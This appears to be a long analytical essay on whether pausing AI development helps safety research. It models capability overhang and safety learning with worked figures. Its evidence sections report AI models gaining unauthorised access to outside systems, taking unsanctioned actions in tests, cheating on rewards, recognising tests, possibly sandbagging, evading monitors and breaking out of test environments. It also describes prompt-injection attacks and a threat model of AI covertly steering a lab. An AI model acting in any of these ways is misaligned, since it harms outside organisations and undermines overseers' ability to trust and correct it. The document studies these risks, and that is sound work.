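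The trend is uneven, however. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's June 2026 finding that Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software, so Astra's improvement is relative to an unusually bad predecessor. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on Anthropic's overall audit and was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests in agent tasks less often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's account, the newest model, Mythos 5.2, matched or beat its recent predecessors on most alignment measures.

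Average rates can also hide rare, serious failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in a set of transcripts that this search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

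In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The disclosures led Anthropic to raise its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". They show that an audit can miss a lot, but not that misbehaviour rises with capability, since one of the four earlier cases involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

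### Other explanations for falling misbehaviour

Models may behave well in tests because they recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card that test awareness limits what its alignment results can show. The news outlet Transformer reported that OpenAI also wrote there that if the model covertly underperformed, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was already covertly underperforming on safety tasks.

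Misbehaviour may also fall because companies put more work into safety, even while the requirement rises. Gan's model measures safety knowledge by the number of times it halves the original hazard, h(C). Suppose the remaining hazard halves from one model to the next, as the rate of rewarded cheating did with Mythos 5.1. If h(C) stayed the same, safety research added one halving and the requirement did not change. If the newer model's greater capability quadrupled h(C), safety research must have added three halvings, and the requirement rose by two. The measured rate of misbehaviour would be the same in both cases, so we cannot infer from it alone whether the requirement rose.

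Companies have added safety work. Anthropic temporarily removed the flawed computer-use environments from future training, added new ones to discourage cheating, and says it is expanding its alignment training to keep pace with its models. OpenAI now uses significant computing power to monitor all external use in which Astra operates tools. To tell the explanations apart, a company could apply an older model's safety training, unchanged, to a newer model and see how much worse the newer one behaved.

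A lower rate of misbehaviour may still be too high for a more capable model, because such a model can do more harm when it acts badly. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic as saying that the model was its best-aligned so far by a significant margin but probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. If misaligned actions became half as common but each was four times as likely to end in catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe would double. Researchers would have to halve the rate of misaligned actions again just to return to the previous level of risk.

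The trend could also stop. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

### Safety methods and larger models

If the requirement is fixed, safety methods should keep working on stronger models. Anthropic's tests of prompt injection provide a limited example. In these attacks, someone hides instructions for a model in material it will read, such as an email. The security company Gray Swan trained attack software against earlier Claude models, then used it on newer ones in coding tasks. With extended reasoning on, the attacks succeeded in 0.3 percent of attempts on Sonnet 5, 2.7 percent on Opus 5 and 9.3 percent on Fable 5.1. A detector that inspects incoming material for hidden instructions cut each rate by a factor of three to seven.

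The detector therefore also worked on the stronger models, but it did not make them as safe as the weaker one. With the detector, attacks still succeeded in 2.1 percent of attempts on Fable 5.1 and 0.1 percent on Sonnet 5. On a separate benchmark with a fixed set of attacks, Fable 5.1 was more robust than Opus 5. Older models answered some requests in place of Fable 5.1, which makes both comparisons less clear. Prompt injection resembles ordinary computer security, Cotton-Barratt's example of a rising requirement, so it may be a poor guide to other parts of AI safety.

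Safety can also cost a model some of its usefulness. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, derived how this cost might change with a model's size. Young treats safety and each capability as directions in the space of a model's internal activity. Where the directions overlap, a change that improves safety also disturbs the capability. Some overlap is inherent in the tasks, and some arises only because a model has to fit many features into a limited number of dimensions. If m′ capabilities overlap with safety only by accident and the model has d dimensions, the cost is approximately:

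τ = τ₀ + m′/d

τ₀ is the inherent part, and τ ranges from 0 (developers can improve safety without changing any capability) to 1 (every safety improvement also changes capability). With 100 accidental overlaps, the second term falls from 2.4 percent at 4,096 dimensions to 0.6 percent at 16,384. But if the number of capabilities grows in proportion to the dimensions, the second term does not fall as models get larger.

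Young's result is theoretical rather than empirical. Developers could test it by plotting the performance lost on each task against model size. A performance loss that shrinks as models grow would suggest accidental overlap, while one that levels off would suggest inherent overlap. Even a shrinking loss would not show that the required safety effort stays constant as capability grows, because a safety method that barely reduces performance can still take years of research to discover.

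### Cotton-Barratt's argument for a peak

Cotton-Barratt's *AI safety tax dynamics* covers the range of capability that no experiment has reached. It argues that AI about as capable as humans would have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. Such an AI would struggle to build an independent base of power. It would also struggle to run a leading AI laboratory in secret, because that would take a great deal of computing power and organisation. It might try to steer an existing company from within, but the company could look for signs of this and would hold the physical power, so the AI would need to keep an overwhelming advantage in information to succeed.

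Moderately superintelligent AI would be more dangerous, and it would probably emerge when capability research was most likely to outpace safety research. Before then, people automate research at human speed, so no field can get too far ahead. AI may then automate some fields well before others. Cotton-Barratt expects capability research to be automated early because its results are easier to measure, while safety research may need a kind of philosophical judgement that AI acquires later. Once AI is strongly superintelligent, it can probably speed up any field, and the balance between capability and safety research will depend on how people divide computing power.

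Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax to have fallen by the time AI reaches strong superintelligence. There is probably a way to build a mind that thinks safely by design and needs little supervision. Moderately superintelligent systems will have worked out much of the general theory, and people will have had much practice aligning dangerous AI. A clearer view of the danger should also make it easier to agree to put the necessary effort into safety.

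The expected fall in required effort is the weakest step in the argument, because it assumes that the dangerous middle period goes well. Moderately superintelligent AI can work out how to make its successors safe only if people can trust its work, and establishing that trust accounts for much of the effort required at the peak. Cotton-Barratt grants that a new kind of AI could also make earlier methods obsolete, but expects some general practices to survive. One reader of the essay estimated only a 30 or 40 percent chance that superintelligence would be philosophically competent by default, even if its developers had succeeded in making it try to do what they wanted.

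The claim about weaker systems also looks less certain than it did in 2024. It depends partly on companies noticing when an AI works against them. But Astra can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers push it to, and Anthropic's first search missed a real incident.

The tax also falls under a fixed requirement, so a falling tax does not mean that the requirement is falling. Because people keep what they have learned, a requirement that falls after its peak calls for no more total delay than one that levels off at the peak. If Cotton-Barratt is right, the total delay therefore has a limit, as it does in the running illustration if the convex curve stops rising at level 15. People would still need further restraint after any pause that ended well before the peak.

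### The evidence side by side

| Observation | Curve it favours | Why it is not decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Højmark and colleagues found that later training stages of o3 sided more with the grader | Rising | One training run, without safety training and mostly on short coding tasks |
| Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight often fails across a large capability gap | Rising | Supervisors may improve along with the models, and success varies greatly by task |
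| Anthropic's older models missed ways of cheating when they checked training tasks | Rising | Weaker models caught more of them with extra computing power |
| OpenAI found that Astra evades monitoring better than Sol | Rising | The evidence comes mainly from tests that told the model to evade monitoring |
| Test awareness shaped choices in more audits of newer Claude models, in the figures cheema collected | Rising | Four models in four months, with no estimate of the effect on behaviour |
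| Anthropic measured less lying and rewarded cheating in newer models | Flat or falling | More safety work could produce the same trend, and the models trained on different mixes of tasks |
| OpenAI recorded half as many serious flags for Astra as for Sol | Flat or falling | Sol was an unusually bad starting point, and Astra may recognise tests |
| A detector reduced prompt injection in weaker and stronger Claude models alike | Flat | The stronger models remained more exposed |

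## Estimating how much capability progress continues during a pause

The delays calculated for the three requirement curves are based on the assumptions that researchers learn about safety at their usual speed during a pause and that developers build up no overhang of unused chips, methods and data. Two numbers correct for these assumptions. The carry-over share (q) is the fraction of normal capability progress that builds up unused during a pause and that developers realise afterwards. The learning ratio (e) is the speed of safety learning during the pause divided by its normal speed.

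### Why the learning ratio has to exceed the carry-over share

Suppose that developers pause for d years. Without an overhang, every later level of capability would arrive d years late. With one, developers come out of the pause holding q × d years' worth of normal progress. Once they have used it, they are behind the full-speed path by only:

delay = d − qd = d(1 − q)

To find the effect on safety knowledge, take a level that developers would have reached after T years at full speed. Researchers, who normally learn s units a year, would have had sT units by then. With the pause, developers reach the level after T + d(1 − q) years. Researchers spend d of those years learning at the rate e × s and the other T − qd years learning at the normal rate, so they have:

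esd + s(T − qd) = sT + sd(e − q)

The pause has changed safety knowledge at that level by:

change = s × d × (e − q)

A pause therefore helps only if e exceeds q. Researchers gain what they learn during the pause but lose what they would have learned during the years of development that the overhang lets companies skip. If q is 1, companies return all the way to the full-speed path, and the pause helps only if researchers learn faster than usual while it lasts.

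In the running example, researchers learn 10 units a year and developers reach level 10, the first dangerous level, in year 5. The table shows how a two-year pause just before level 10 would change the safety margin at level 12 if developers used up their overhang as soon as the pause ended.

| Two-year pause | Delay | Change in safety knowledge | Knowledge at level 12 | Margin, fixed curve | Margin, linear curve | Margin, convex curve |
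|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | – | – | 60 | −10 | −24 | −40.8 |
| q = 0, e = 1 | 2 years | +20 | 80 | +10 | −4 | −20.8 |
| q = 0.5, e = 1 | 1 year | +10 | 70 | 0 | −14 | −30.8 |
| q = 0.5, e = 0.3 | 1 year | −4 | 56 | −14 | −28 | −44.8 |

When q is 0.5 and e is 0.3, the pause does harm because researchers learn 6 units in two years but then miss the 10 units they would have learned while developers advanced from level 10 to level 12.

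The rule assumes that safety learning returns to its normal speed after the pause, that the requirement depends only on capability, and that catch-up is complete, meaning that developers have used the whole overhang by the level in question. The pause has a better effect at levels developers reach before catch-up is complete. In the harmful case, researchers have 56 units when developers reach level 10, compared with 50 at full speed, so the pause helps at level 10 but hurts from level 12 onward.

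Under these assumptions, the shape of the requirement curve determines how much the gain from a pause helps and how long it lasts, but not whether the pause helps or hurts. Under the fixed curve, 10 extra units close the shortfall at level 12, and no shortfall appears later. Under the linear curve, the full-speed shortfall grows by 2 units per level, so 10 units make up for five levels of progress. Under the convex curve, the shortfall near level 12 grows by about 12 units per level, so 10 units make up for less than one level.

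The shape of the requirement curve can determine whether a pause helps or harms safety if one kind of safety knowledge cannot substitute for another. Suppose developers pause for four years with q = 0.5 and e = 1. The rule gives a gain of 20 units, but the overhang takes developers straight from level 10 to level 14. If level 14 requires knowledge that researchers can gain only by studying level 12 models, they have no time to gain it, whereas at full speed they would have had a year. This problem does not arise under a fixed requirement, because level 14 requires nothing new.

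Fast catch-up might also raise the requirement, for instance because auditors have less time to examine each model. If jumping two levels at once added 15 units to the requirement, a gain of 10 would become a loss of 5. In Gan's model, however, faster catch-up can lower the total risk.

### Splitting progress into chips and methods

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* measures an overhang by how far developers could quickly scale up their training if they wanted to and had permission. A company that stopped enlarging its training runs might later resume at its old rate (q = 0) or catch up to where it would have been (q = 1). *Cruxes for overhang* places the outcome "somewhere in the middle" without giving a number.

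A better estimate has to start from what drives capability progress when there is no pause. Companies use more computing power each year, and better training methods and data let them get more out of each unit of it. Their staff, and increasingly their AI systems, do the research behind those improvements.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a simple model of how these inputs combine. They measured capability by METR's time horizon and assumed that it depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Growth rates then add up:

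growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of efficiency)

γ is estimated at about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the time horizon nearly three times as long. Efficiency improves through experiments, which also need compute, and each improvement may make the next one harder to find. In the long run, efficiency therefore grows in proportion to experimental compute. If a company's compute grows half as fast, its time horizon also grows half as fast.

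To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose developers used the same methods for every size. The time horizon rose with training compute in a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales. A single slope for both families explained 91 percent of the variation, or 95 percent after correcting for how efficiently the developers had balanced model size against data. The trend flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers did not consider evidence from only two families decisive.

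They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests. These dates are outdated because they assume that the time horizon doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year, while the recent rise in Epoch AI's index corresponds to about sevenfold growth. For a pause, how closely progress depends on compute matters more than the dates themselves.

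The study also makes it possible to divide up full-speed progress. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year, and they cite growth in training compute of four- to fivefold. On a logarithmic scale, this attributes roughly 54 percent of progress to compute and 46 percent to methods and data. The split is uncertain: their confidence interval for efficiency would allow methods and data anything from 31 to 71 percent. With the central figures:

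q = 0.54k + 0.46m

Here k is the fraction of normal compute growth that continues during the pause, and m is the fraction of normal progress in methods and data that continues.

If chip production stops but research goes on, k is 0 and m depends on how quickly researchers run out of ideas they can test with existing chips. In the model, efficiency starts out growing at its normal rate g and slows as ideas get harder to find. After d years, the fraction of normal progress is:

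m = ln(1 + βgd) / (βgd)

β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and g is 1.265 a year, the logarithmic form of 3.5-fold annual growth. With an illustrative β of 1, m is about 0.5 over a two-year pause and 0.2 over a ten-year pause. The longer a pause with frozen chip stocks lasts, the smaller the share of normal progress that accumulates during it.

| What people stop | k | m | q over two years |
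|---|---|---|---|
| Only the training of more capable models | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| That training, and research on methods and data | 1 | 0 | 0.54 |
| That training, and chip production | 0 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| That training, the research and chip production | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are rough figures from a simple model, but they show how much q depends on what the pause covers. If the pause only bans training a stronger model, and companies can still buy chips and do research as usual, almost nothing stops them from catching up. Safety researchers would then have to learn at nearly full speed or faster for the pause to help. If chip production also stops, a learning ratio of a quarter is enough.

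### Methods, data and staff

The value of m depends on whether people can improve methods and data without training larger models. Data may be easier to improve. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published training recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two-thirds of the gain.

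Collecting and filtering text does not require a more capable model, so much of this work could continue during a pause. A rule that restricted research on algorithms but not work on data might miss the larger part of capability progress. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) avoid this gap by counting data generation and filtering as capability research in their proposed limits on computing power.

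However, Patel and Han's experiment may understate the contribution of algorithms because it used small training runs. Some algorithms help only slightly in small runs but much more in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient.

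Such algorithms could raise or lower q. Researchers limited to small experiments might overlook a technique that works well only at scale, and so make less progress during the pause. But they might also collect techniques that seem modest in small experiments and turn out to be powerful in the first large run after the pause. Regulators who estimated the overhang from small experiments would then underestimate it.

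Staff work is harder to pause, because engineers can keep thinking about research and the company's existing AI systems stay in use. Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to their model. With OpenAI's staff growing by 60 percent a year, halving compute growth reduced time-horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. By extrapolation, halting compute growth completely would still leave about a tenth of normal progress in the long run, as long as staff kept growing at that rate.

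AI systems doing research may contribute a good deal more. Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as capability progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and it said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, based on a METR investigation of Anthropic, that the company has already crossed it.

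A pause would not undo that acceleration, since the models responsible for it already exist, but it would stop any further acceleration from newer models. If research without a pause would have become much faster within a year or two, the research that continues during a pause is a smaller fraction of it, so q is lower. This is a reason to expect a lower q for a pause in the middle of the takeoff period than for an equally long pause before it, although more progress would be stored up in absolute terms if research were already running faster.

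### Takeoff with a tenth of the compute

Whitfill and colleagues' model rules out AI researchers continuing to improve software quickly without more chips. A July 2026 analysis based on the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress, allows for it. The analysis compares two companies that reach the same milestone. One keeps its computing power for research and development, and the other loses nine-tenths of it, with equal cuts to experiments, AI research agents and final training runs. In the median estimate, the second company takes about six times as long to reach the next milestone, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

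The slowdown is smaller than tenfold because software keeps improving. The analysis treats AI development as one continuous training run, in which capability (K) grows at the relative rate:

rate of progress = H × A / K

H is the hardware devoted to training and A is the efficiency of the software. Cutting H to a tenth immediately cuts the rate to a tenth. K then grows slowly while A continues to improve, so the rate partly recovers. When the company reaches any given capability, it has better software than its rival had at that capability, because it needed better software to reach it with less hardware. If the final slowdown is a factor of N, the company's software is 10/N times as efficient as its rival's was.

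Better software is also harder to improve further, which limits the recovery. If the cut reduces research effort by a factor of r, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, the slowdown works out at:

N = (r × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

If ideas never got harder to find, N would equal r, and if they got harder to find extremely quickly, N would approach 10. With β = 1 and a fourfold reduction in research effort, N is the square root of 40, or about 6.3.

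If companies kept using a tenth of their research compute for capability work during a pause, secretly or through a loophole, they would progress at about a sixth of the speed they could manage with all of it. That alone would put q at about 0.17, or between 0.13 and 0.29 over the whole interval. These values slightly overestimate q because they assume that a company working at full speed has a fixed amount of compute, when its compute would grow.

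The analysis also implies that even a severe cut in computing power creates some overhang if the chips remain available. With N = 6, the restricted company's software is 10/6, or about 1.7, times as efficient as its rival's was at the same capability. Once the company has all its chips again, it progresses about 1.7 times as fast as its rival did at that point, until the advantage wears off. The analysis may overstate how much progress the restricted company makes, because real developers sometimes have to start a training run from scratch, which is far slower with a tenth of the chips.

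### The jump in OpenAI's pretraining

Recent data from OpenAI may show an overhang being released. Pachocki (2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. To calculate the loss, developers take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, then average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower loss means better predictions.

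*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) analyses the losses of 13 OpenAI models on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. It fits one straight line to the losses before a break in February 2026 and another to those after it. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the break and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls as much in under four months as it used to in two years.

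The forum user gw (2026) suggests a mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years while research continued and chips accumulated. In this account, when OpenAI solved the problem, it applied the stored-up research and then used the spare computing power in a few successively larger training runs. Mowshowitz (2026) likewise notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart, but has improved a great deal since GPT-5.3.

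If gw is right, OpenAI went through something like an accidental pause in pretraining while it kept buying chips and doing research as normal. In the model above, q is near 1 for such a pause, which fits the steep fall in loss afterwards. By gw's account, outsiders estimate that the largest training runs last three or four months, and OpenAI needed five or six months to get from the first improved model to GPT-6.2. This suggests that developers would need perhaps half a year to use a large overhang, which would give safety researchers more time than the table does, since the table assumes instant catch-up.

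Another possibility is that AI systems have sped up OpenAI's research. That would also point to a high q, because the systems would remain available during a pause. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of more chips from the effect of better methods.

The break could also be partly an illusion. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into pieces, which may affect the comparison, and it acknowledges that the test sample is small. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader measures of capability, including Epoch AI's index,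 show no such break. METR's tentative explanation for the discrepancy is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Because OpenAI's capability progress continued while its pretraining stalled, this case is evidence about the overhang in one stage of training and cannot provide a value of q for a full pause.

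### The overhang objection

Some people conclude that a pause would make things worse. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* describes their argument. If capability jumped after a pause, safety researchers would have less time to work with the most advanced models, and society would have less time to get used to each level of capability before the next. It might then be better not to pause, and to hope that a shortage of computing power keeps progress smooth.

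In these terms, the objection is that q may exceed e. An overhang alone does not show this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that almost every proposal for slowing AI creates some overhang, and that the overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained first. They still support a limit on pretraining loss, even though companies could keep improving their algorithms while it was in force and catch up quickly if it ended. But they would prefer a limit that also restricted research on pretraining algorithms, which would lower m.

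*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* disputes that racing ahead keeps progress smooth. An AI that needed much of the world's computing power to run might soon discover algorithms and chip designs that made it possible to run a thousand AIs smarter than any human. Also, once training ends, the chips used to train a model can run many copies of it. The essay adds that in 2023 Sam Altman cited the overhang as a reason to move quickly, and then set about building far more computing hardware. If these points are right, developers face sudden jumps in capability whether or not they pause. That weakens the case against pausing, but it does not show that a pause would leave researchers better prepared for a jump.

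History offers little guidance about how large q would be. PulseAugur's *AI safety researchers debate hardware overhang risk from paused development* summarizes the search for precedents and reports that it found no clear examples of overhang in other technologies. Warships may be a partial example. A comment on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* describes tonnage data from 1865 to 2011 that seem to show an overhang for the US navy between the world wars, and maybe for the Italian navy, but not for the other great powers.

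The lack of precedents is only mildly reassuring. One explanation, from the AI Impacts blog, is that most technologies are held back by research into the technology itself, so little accumulates when that research stops. AI may instead be held back by computing power, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not developers pause.

A gradual restart would give researchers more time at each level. In the harmful case from the first table, where q is 0.5 and e is 0.3, suppose a speed limit holds developers to three levels a year after the pause, compared with two at full speed. They reach level 12 when researchers have about 63 units, which is 3 more than at full speed rather than 4 fewer. But the speed limit moves the loss to a higher level without removing it, since developers finish catching up at level 16, where researchers have 76 units instead of 80.

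If the limit held developers to their normal two levels a year, they would never catch up, and researchers would keep a gain of 6 units for as long as the limit lasted. Larsen and colleagues mention this possibility, in which governments or companies lift the restrictions only gradually or not at all. But the stored-up progress would remain available, so someone could leak or steal the unused methods, and a company that broke the agreement could advance very quickly. People would have to enforce the limit long after the pause had ended.

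Halting chip production as well would address the cause of the overhang. By the rough split above, it would remove the 54 percent of normal progress that comes from more computing power. It would also slow the search for better methods, because researchers would lack the chips for larger experiments. It would work less well if manufacturers spent the pause building more factories and designing faster chips, because they could then sell large numbers of chips soon after it ended. It would also leave other users short of chips, including the safety researchers whose learning the pause is supposed to support.

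## Estimating how much safety research can achieve without newer models

A pause adds to safety knowledge only if the learning ratio e exceeds the carry-over share q, meaning that researchers learn fast enough to outweigh the capability progress that builds up unused. Nobody has measured e. It could be above 1 if companies moved people and computing power from capability research to safety research. It could be far below 1 if researchers needed newer models to make progress, or ran out of questions they could answer using existing models.

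### What raises and lowers the learning ratio

The think tank IFP suggests that "pacing" should mean setting risk thresholds for automated AI research and giving companies that cross one incentives to move talent and computing power elsewhere. Those resources could go to spreading existing AI more widely or to making further automation safer, but only the safety research raises e. If most of the spare chips went to serving customers, safety researchers would learn only slightly faster than before.

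Doubling the people and chips in safety research would probably not double its speed. Capability researchers who moved to safety would need time to learn the field, and some would duplicate each other's work. A long pause might also reduce the income that pays for safety research, if customers spend less on models that have stopped improving.

A pause would let researchers finish studying a model before a newer one replaces it. If development continues at full speed, a safety finding can be out of date by the time it is published. For example, Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could reinvent a training method they had never seen. Before they finished the write-up, companies released newer models whose training data probably included the method.

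Researchers can also learn only a limited amount from existing models. In the running example, they normally learn 10 units a year. Suppose that they can learn only 20 more units from existing models, and that their learning slows from the normal rate in proportion to the amount left to learn. They then learn 12.6 units in two years (e = 0.63) and 17.3 units in four (e = 0.43). If q is 0.5 throughout, a two-year pause gains 2.6 units of safety knowledge and a four-year pause loses 2.7.

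### Keeping the best model or losing access to it

People who say that a pause would cut researchers off from frontier models may mean that researchers would miss only models not yet built, or that they would also lose the best existing one. A pause alone leaves existing systems in use, so researchers can keep studying the best of them. If a government or company also withdraws that model, researchers have to fall back on weaker ones, and e falls much further.

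Researchers can lose access to new models even without a pause. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that in June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to selected partners, while a US export-control directive was keeping Anthropic's Fable 5 from the public. Outside researchers also usually get access later than company staff. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment in July ran on unreleased models, which independent researchers could not have examined beforehand.

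A pause could therefore improve access for some researchers. If companies stopped training stronger models and gave outside safety teams access to their internal ones, those teams could work on the most capable existing systems. Developers of open models could also catch up with the frontier without breaking the pause, which would let anyone inspect the internals of models that capable.

### The feedback-loop argument

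In a 2023 debate about pausing AI, the researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would damage safety research by breaking its feedback loop. People rarely get a complex system right at the first attempt, so they build it, see what goes wrong, correct it and try again. A pause would force alignment researchers to test their ideas on models no more powerful than GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well.

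Belrose drew evidence from the history of the field. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, and worked mainly on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. Belrose judged that this work had achieved very little and had spread some misleading ideas, while methods developed on real language models, such as training on human feedback, had achieved much more. Belrose expected a pause to bring back the earlier conditions, with plausible but false ideas becoming orthodoxy because no experiment could refute them.

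The history is weak evidence about a pause today. Researchers before 2020 had no capable models, whereas researchers in a pause now would keep models that can recognise tests, evade monitors and break into other companies' systems, so they would have plenty of misbehaviour to experiment on. The historical argument was stronger in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much, as Amodei has pointed out. Critics also pointed out that the failure of early theory does not show that later methods solve the problem. Training on human feedback might teach a model to play a pleasant character without changing what it would do with more power.

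Some supporters of a pause reply that if a safety method works only when researchers can adjust it on the newest model, it probably won't protect anyone from far stronger models. They think the purpose of a pause is to find methods that keep working as capability grows, and that researchers should be able to look for these without a constant supply of new models.

This reply is right about what a lasting solution has to do, but researchers still need stronger models to find out whether they have one. Suppose a method has a 25 percent chance of failing at each new generation of models. If nobody checks and repairs it, the chance that it still works after four generations is 0.75⁴, or about 32 percent. With a 5 percent chance of failure per generation, it is about 81 percent.

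The same calculation applies to everything researchers learn in a pause. If they learned at their normal speed (e = 1), but each result had a 25 percent chance of failing at each new model generation, the effective e would be only about 0.56 after two generations and 0.32 after four. With q at 0.5, the pause would barely help after two generations and would do harm after four. This assumes that nobody repairs the failed methods, and that the learning lost to the overhang would have kept its full value because it would have come from newer models.

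A feedback loop needs both new models, which full-speed development supplies, and time to study and correct each one, which a pause supplies. Belrose's argument is therefore strongest when researchers have already learned most of what they can from existing models, and weakest when companies are releasing models faster than anyone can examine them. It may also be a reason to wait for stronger models before pausing, a possibility that Grace listed in 2022.

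### Which research needs newer models

Theoretical research, such as Young's 2026 formula for how much a safety improvement reduces capability, depends least on newer models. Researchers could do it throughout a pause, although they might have to wait until afterwards to test its predictions on larger models.

Much research on the inner workings of models, such as Manek's 2026 study of test awareness, uses small open models. This work could continue at full speed during a pause, even if companies withdrew their best models.

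Other research needs models capable enough to show the behaviour being studied. Højmark and colleagues could study how reward-seeking grows because OpenAI had trained o3 and kept versions from different stages. Researchers who keep the best models can continue studying behaviours those models already show, but not behaviours that first appear at higher capability. Most of this work stops if they lose the models.

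A pause would completely stop tests of new systems, because there would be none to test. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's latest evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. During a pause, METR wouldn't need to produce updates like this, and its staff could spend the time building better tests. But anything they could learn only from a new model's unexpected behavior would have to wait.

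The following shares and speeds are invented, but they show how the mix of research determines e. A speed of 1 is normal.

| Kind of research | Share of normal safety learning | Speed if researchers keep the best models | Speed if they lose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Experiments on small open models | 30% | 1 | 1 |
| Study of behaviours in capable models | 40% | 0.5 | 0 |
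| Tests of new systems | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Learning ratio (e) | | 0.6 | 0.4 |

With q at 0.5, a two-year pause would gain 2 units of safety knowledge if researchers kept access to the best models and lose 2 units if they did not. If extra people and chips made all the remaining research 50 percent faster, e would rise to 0.9 with the best models and 0.6 without them, and the pause would gain 8 units or 2 units respectively. The least reliable inputs to any such estimate are the shares of safety knowledge that come from each kind of work, because nobody records them.

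### Whether findings carry over to larger models

The value of research on small models depends on how often its results hold for large ones. Anthropic provided a striking failure in an experiment on weak supervision, in which a weaker model acts as teacher to a stronger one. The setup imitates a future in which people have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. The measure of success was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

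gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's full potential − teacher's score)

The student model had 4 billion parameters and its teacher had half a billion. The score runs from 0, where the student does no better than its teacher, to 1, where it reaches its full potential. Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. According to The Decoder, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days, sharing ideas through a forum. They reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

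Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it applied the winning method to Claude Sonnet, one of its production models, according to gentic.news. A pause that relied on small models could produce many results like this, which look like nearly complete solutions until someone tries them at scale. But this was only one method, and a non-significant result does not prove that it had no effect. The production model also differed from the small ones in more than size.

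Other findings have carried over better between models. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents real research questions. The agent studying the personas that language models adopt found that traits it had trained into a model did not spread to untrained behaviours, and this held in Qwen models from 3 to 14 billion parameters and in a Llama 3 model. However, the Qwen models differ less than fivefold in size, and the experts who reviewed the agent's paper thought its methods were poor. Anthropic's detector for hidden instructions is better evidence because it reduced successful attacks on both weaker and stronger Claude models, including models near the frontier.

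Results can also change irregularly with model size, as Manek's did in the Qwen 2.5 family. Someone who had studied only the models with up to 3 billion parameters would have predicted a change in the wrong direction for the next larger model.

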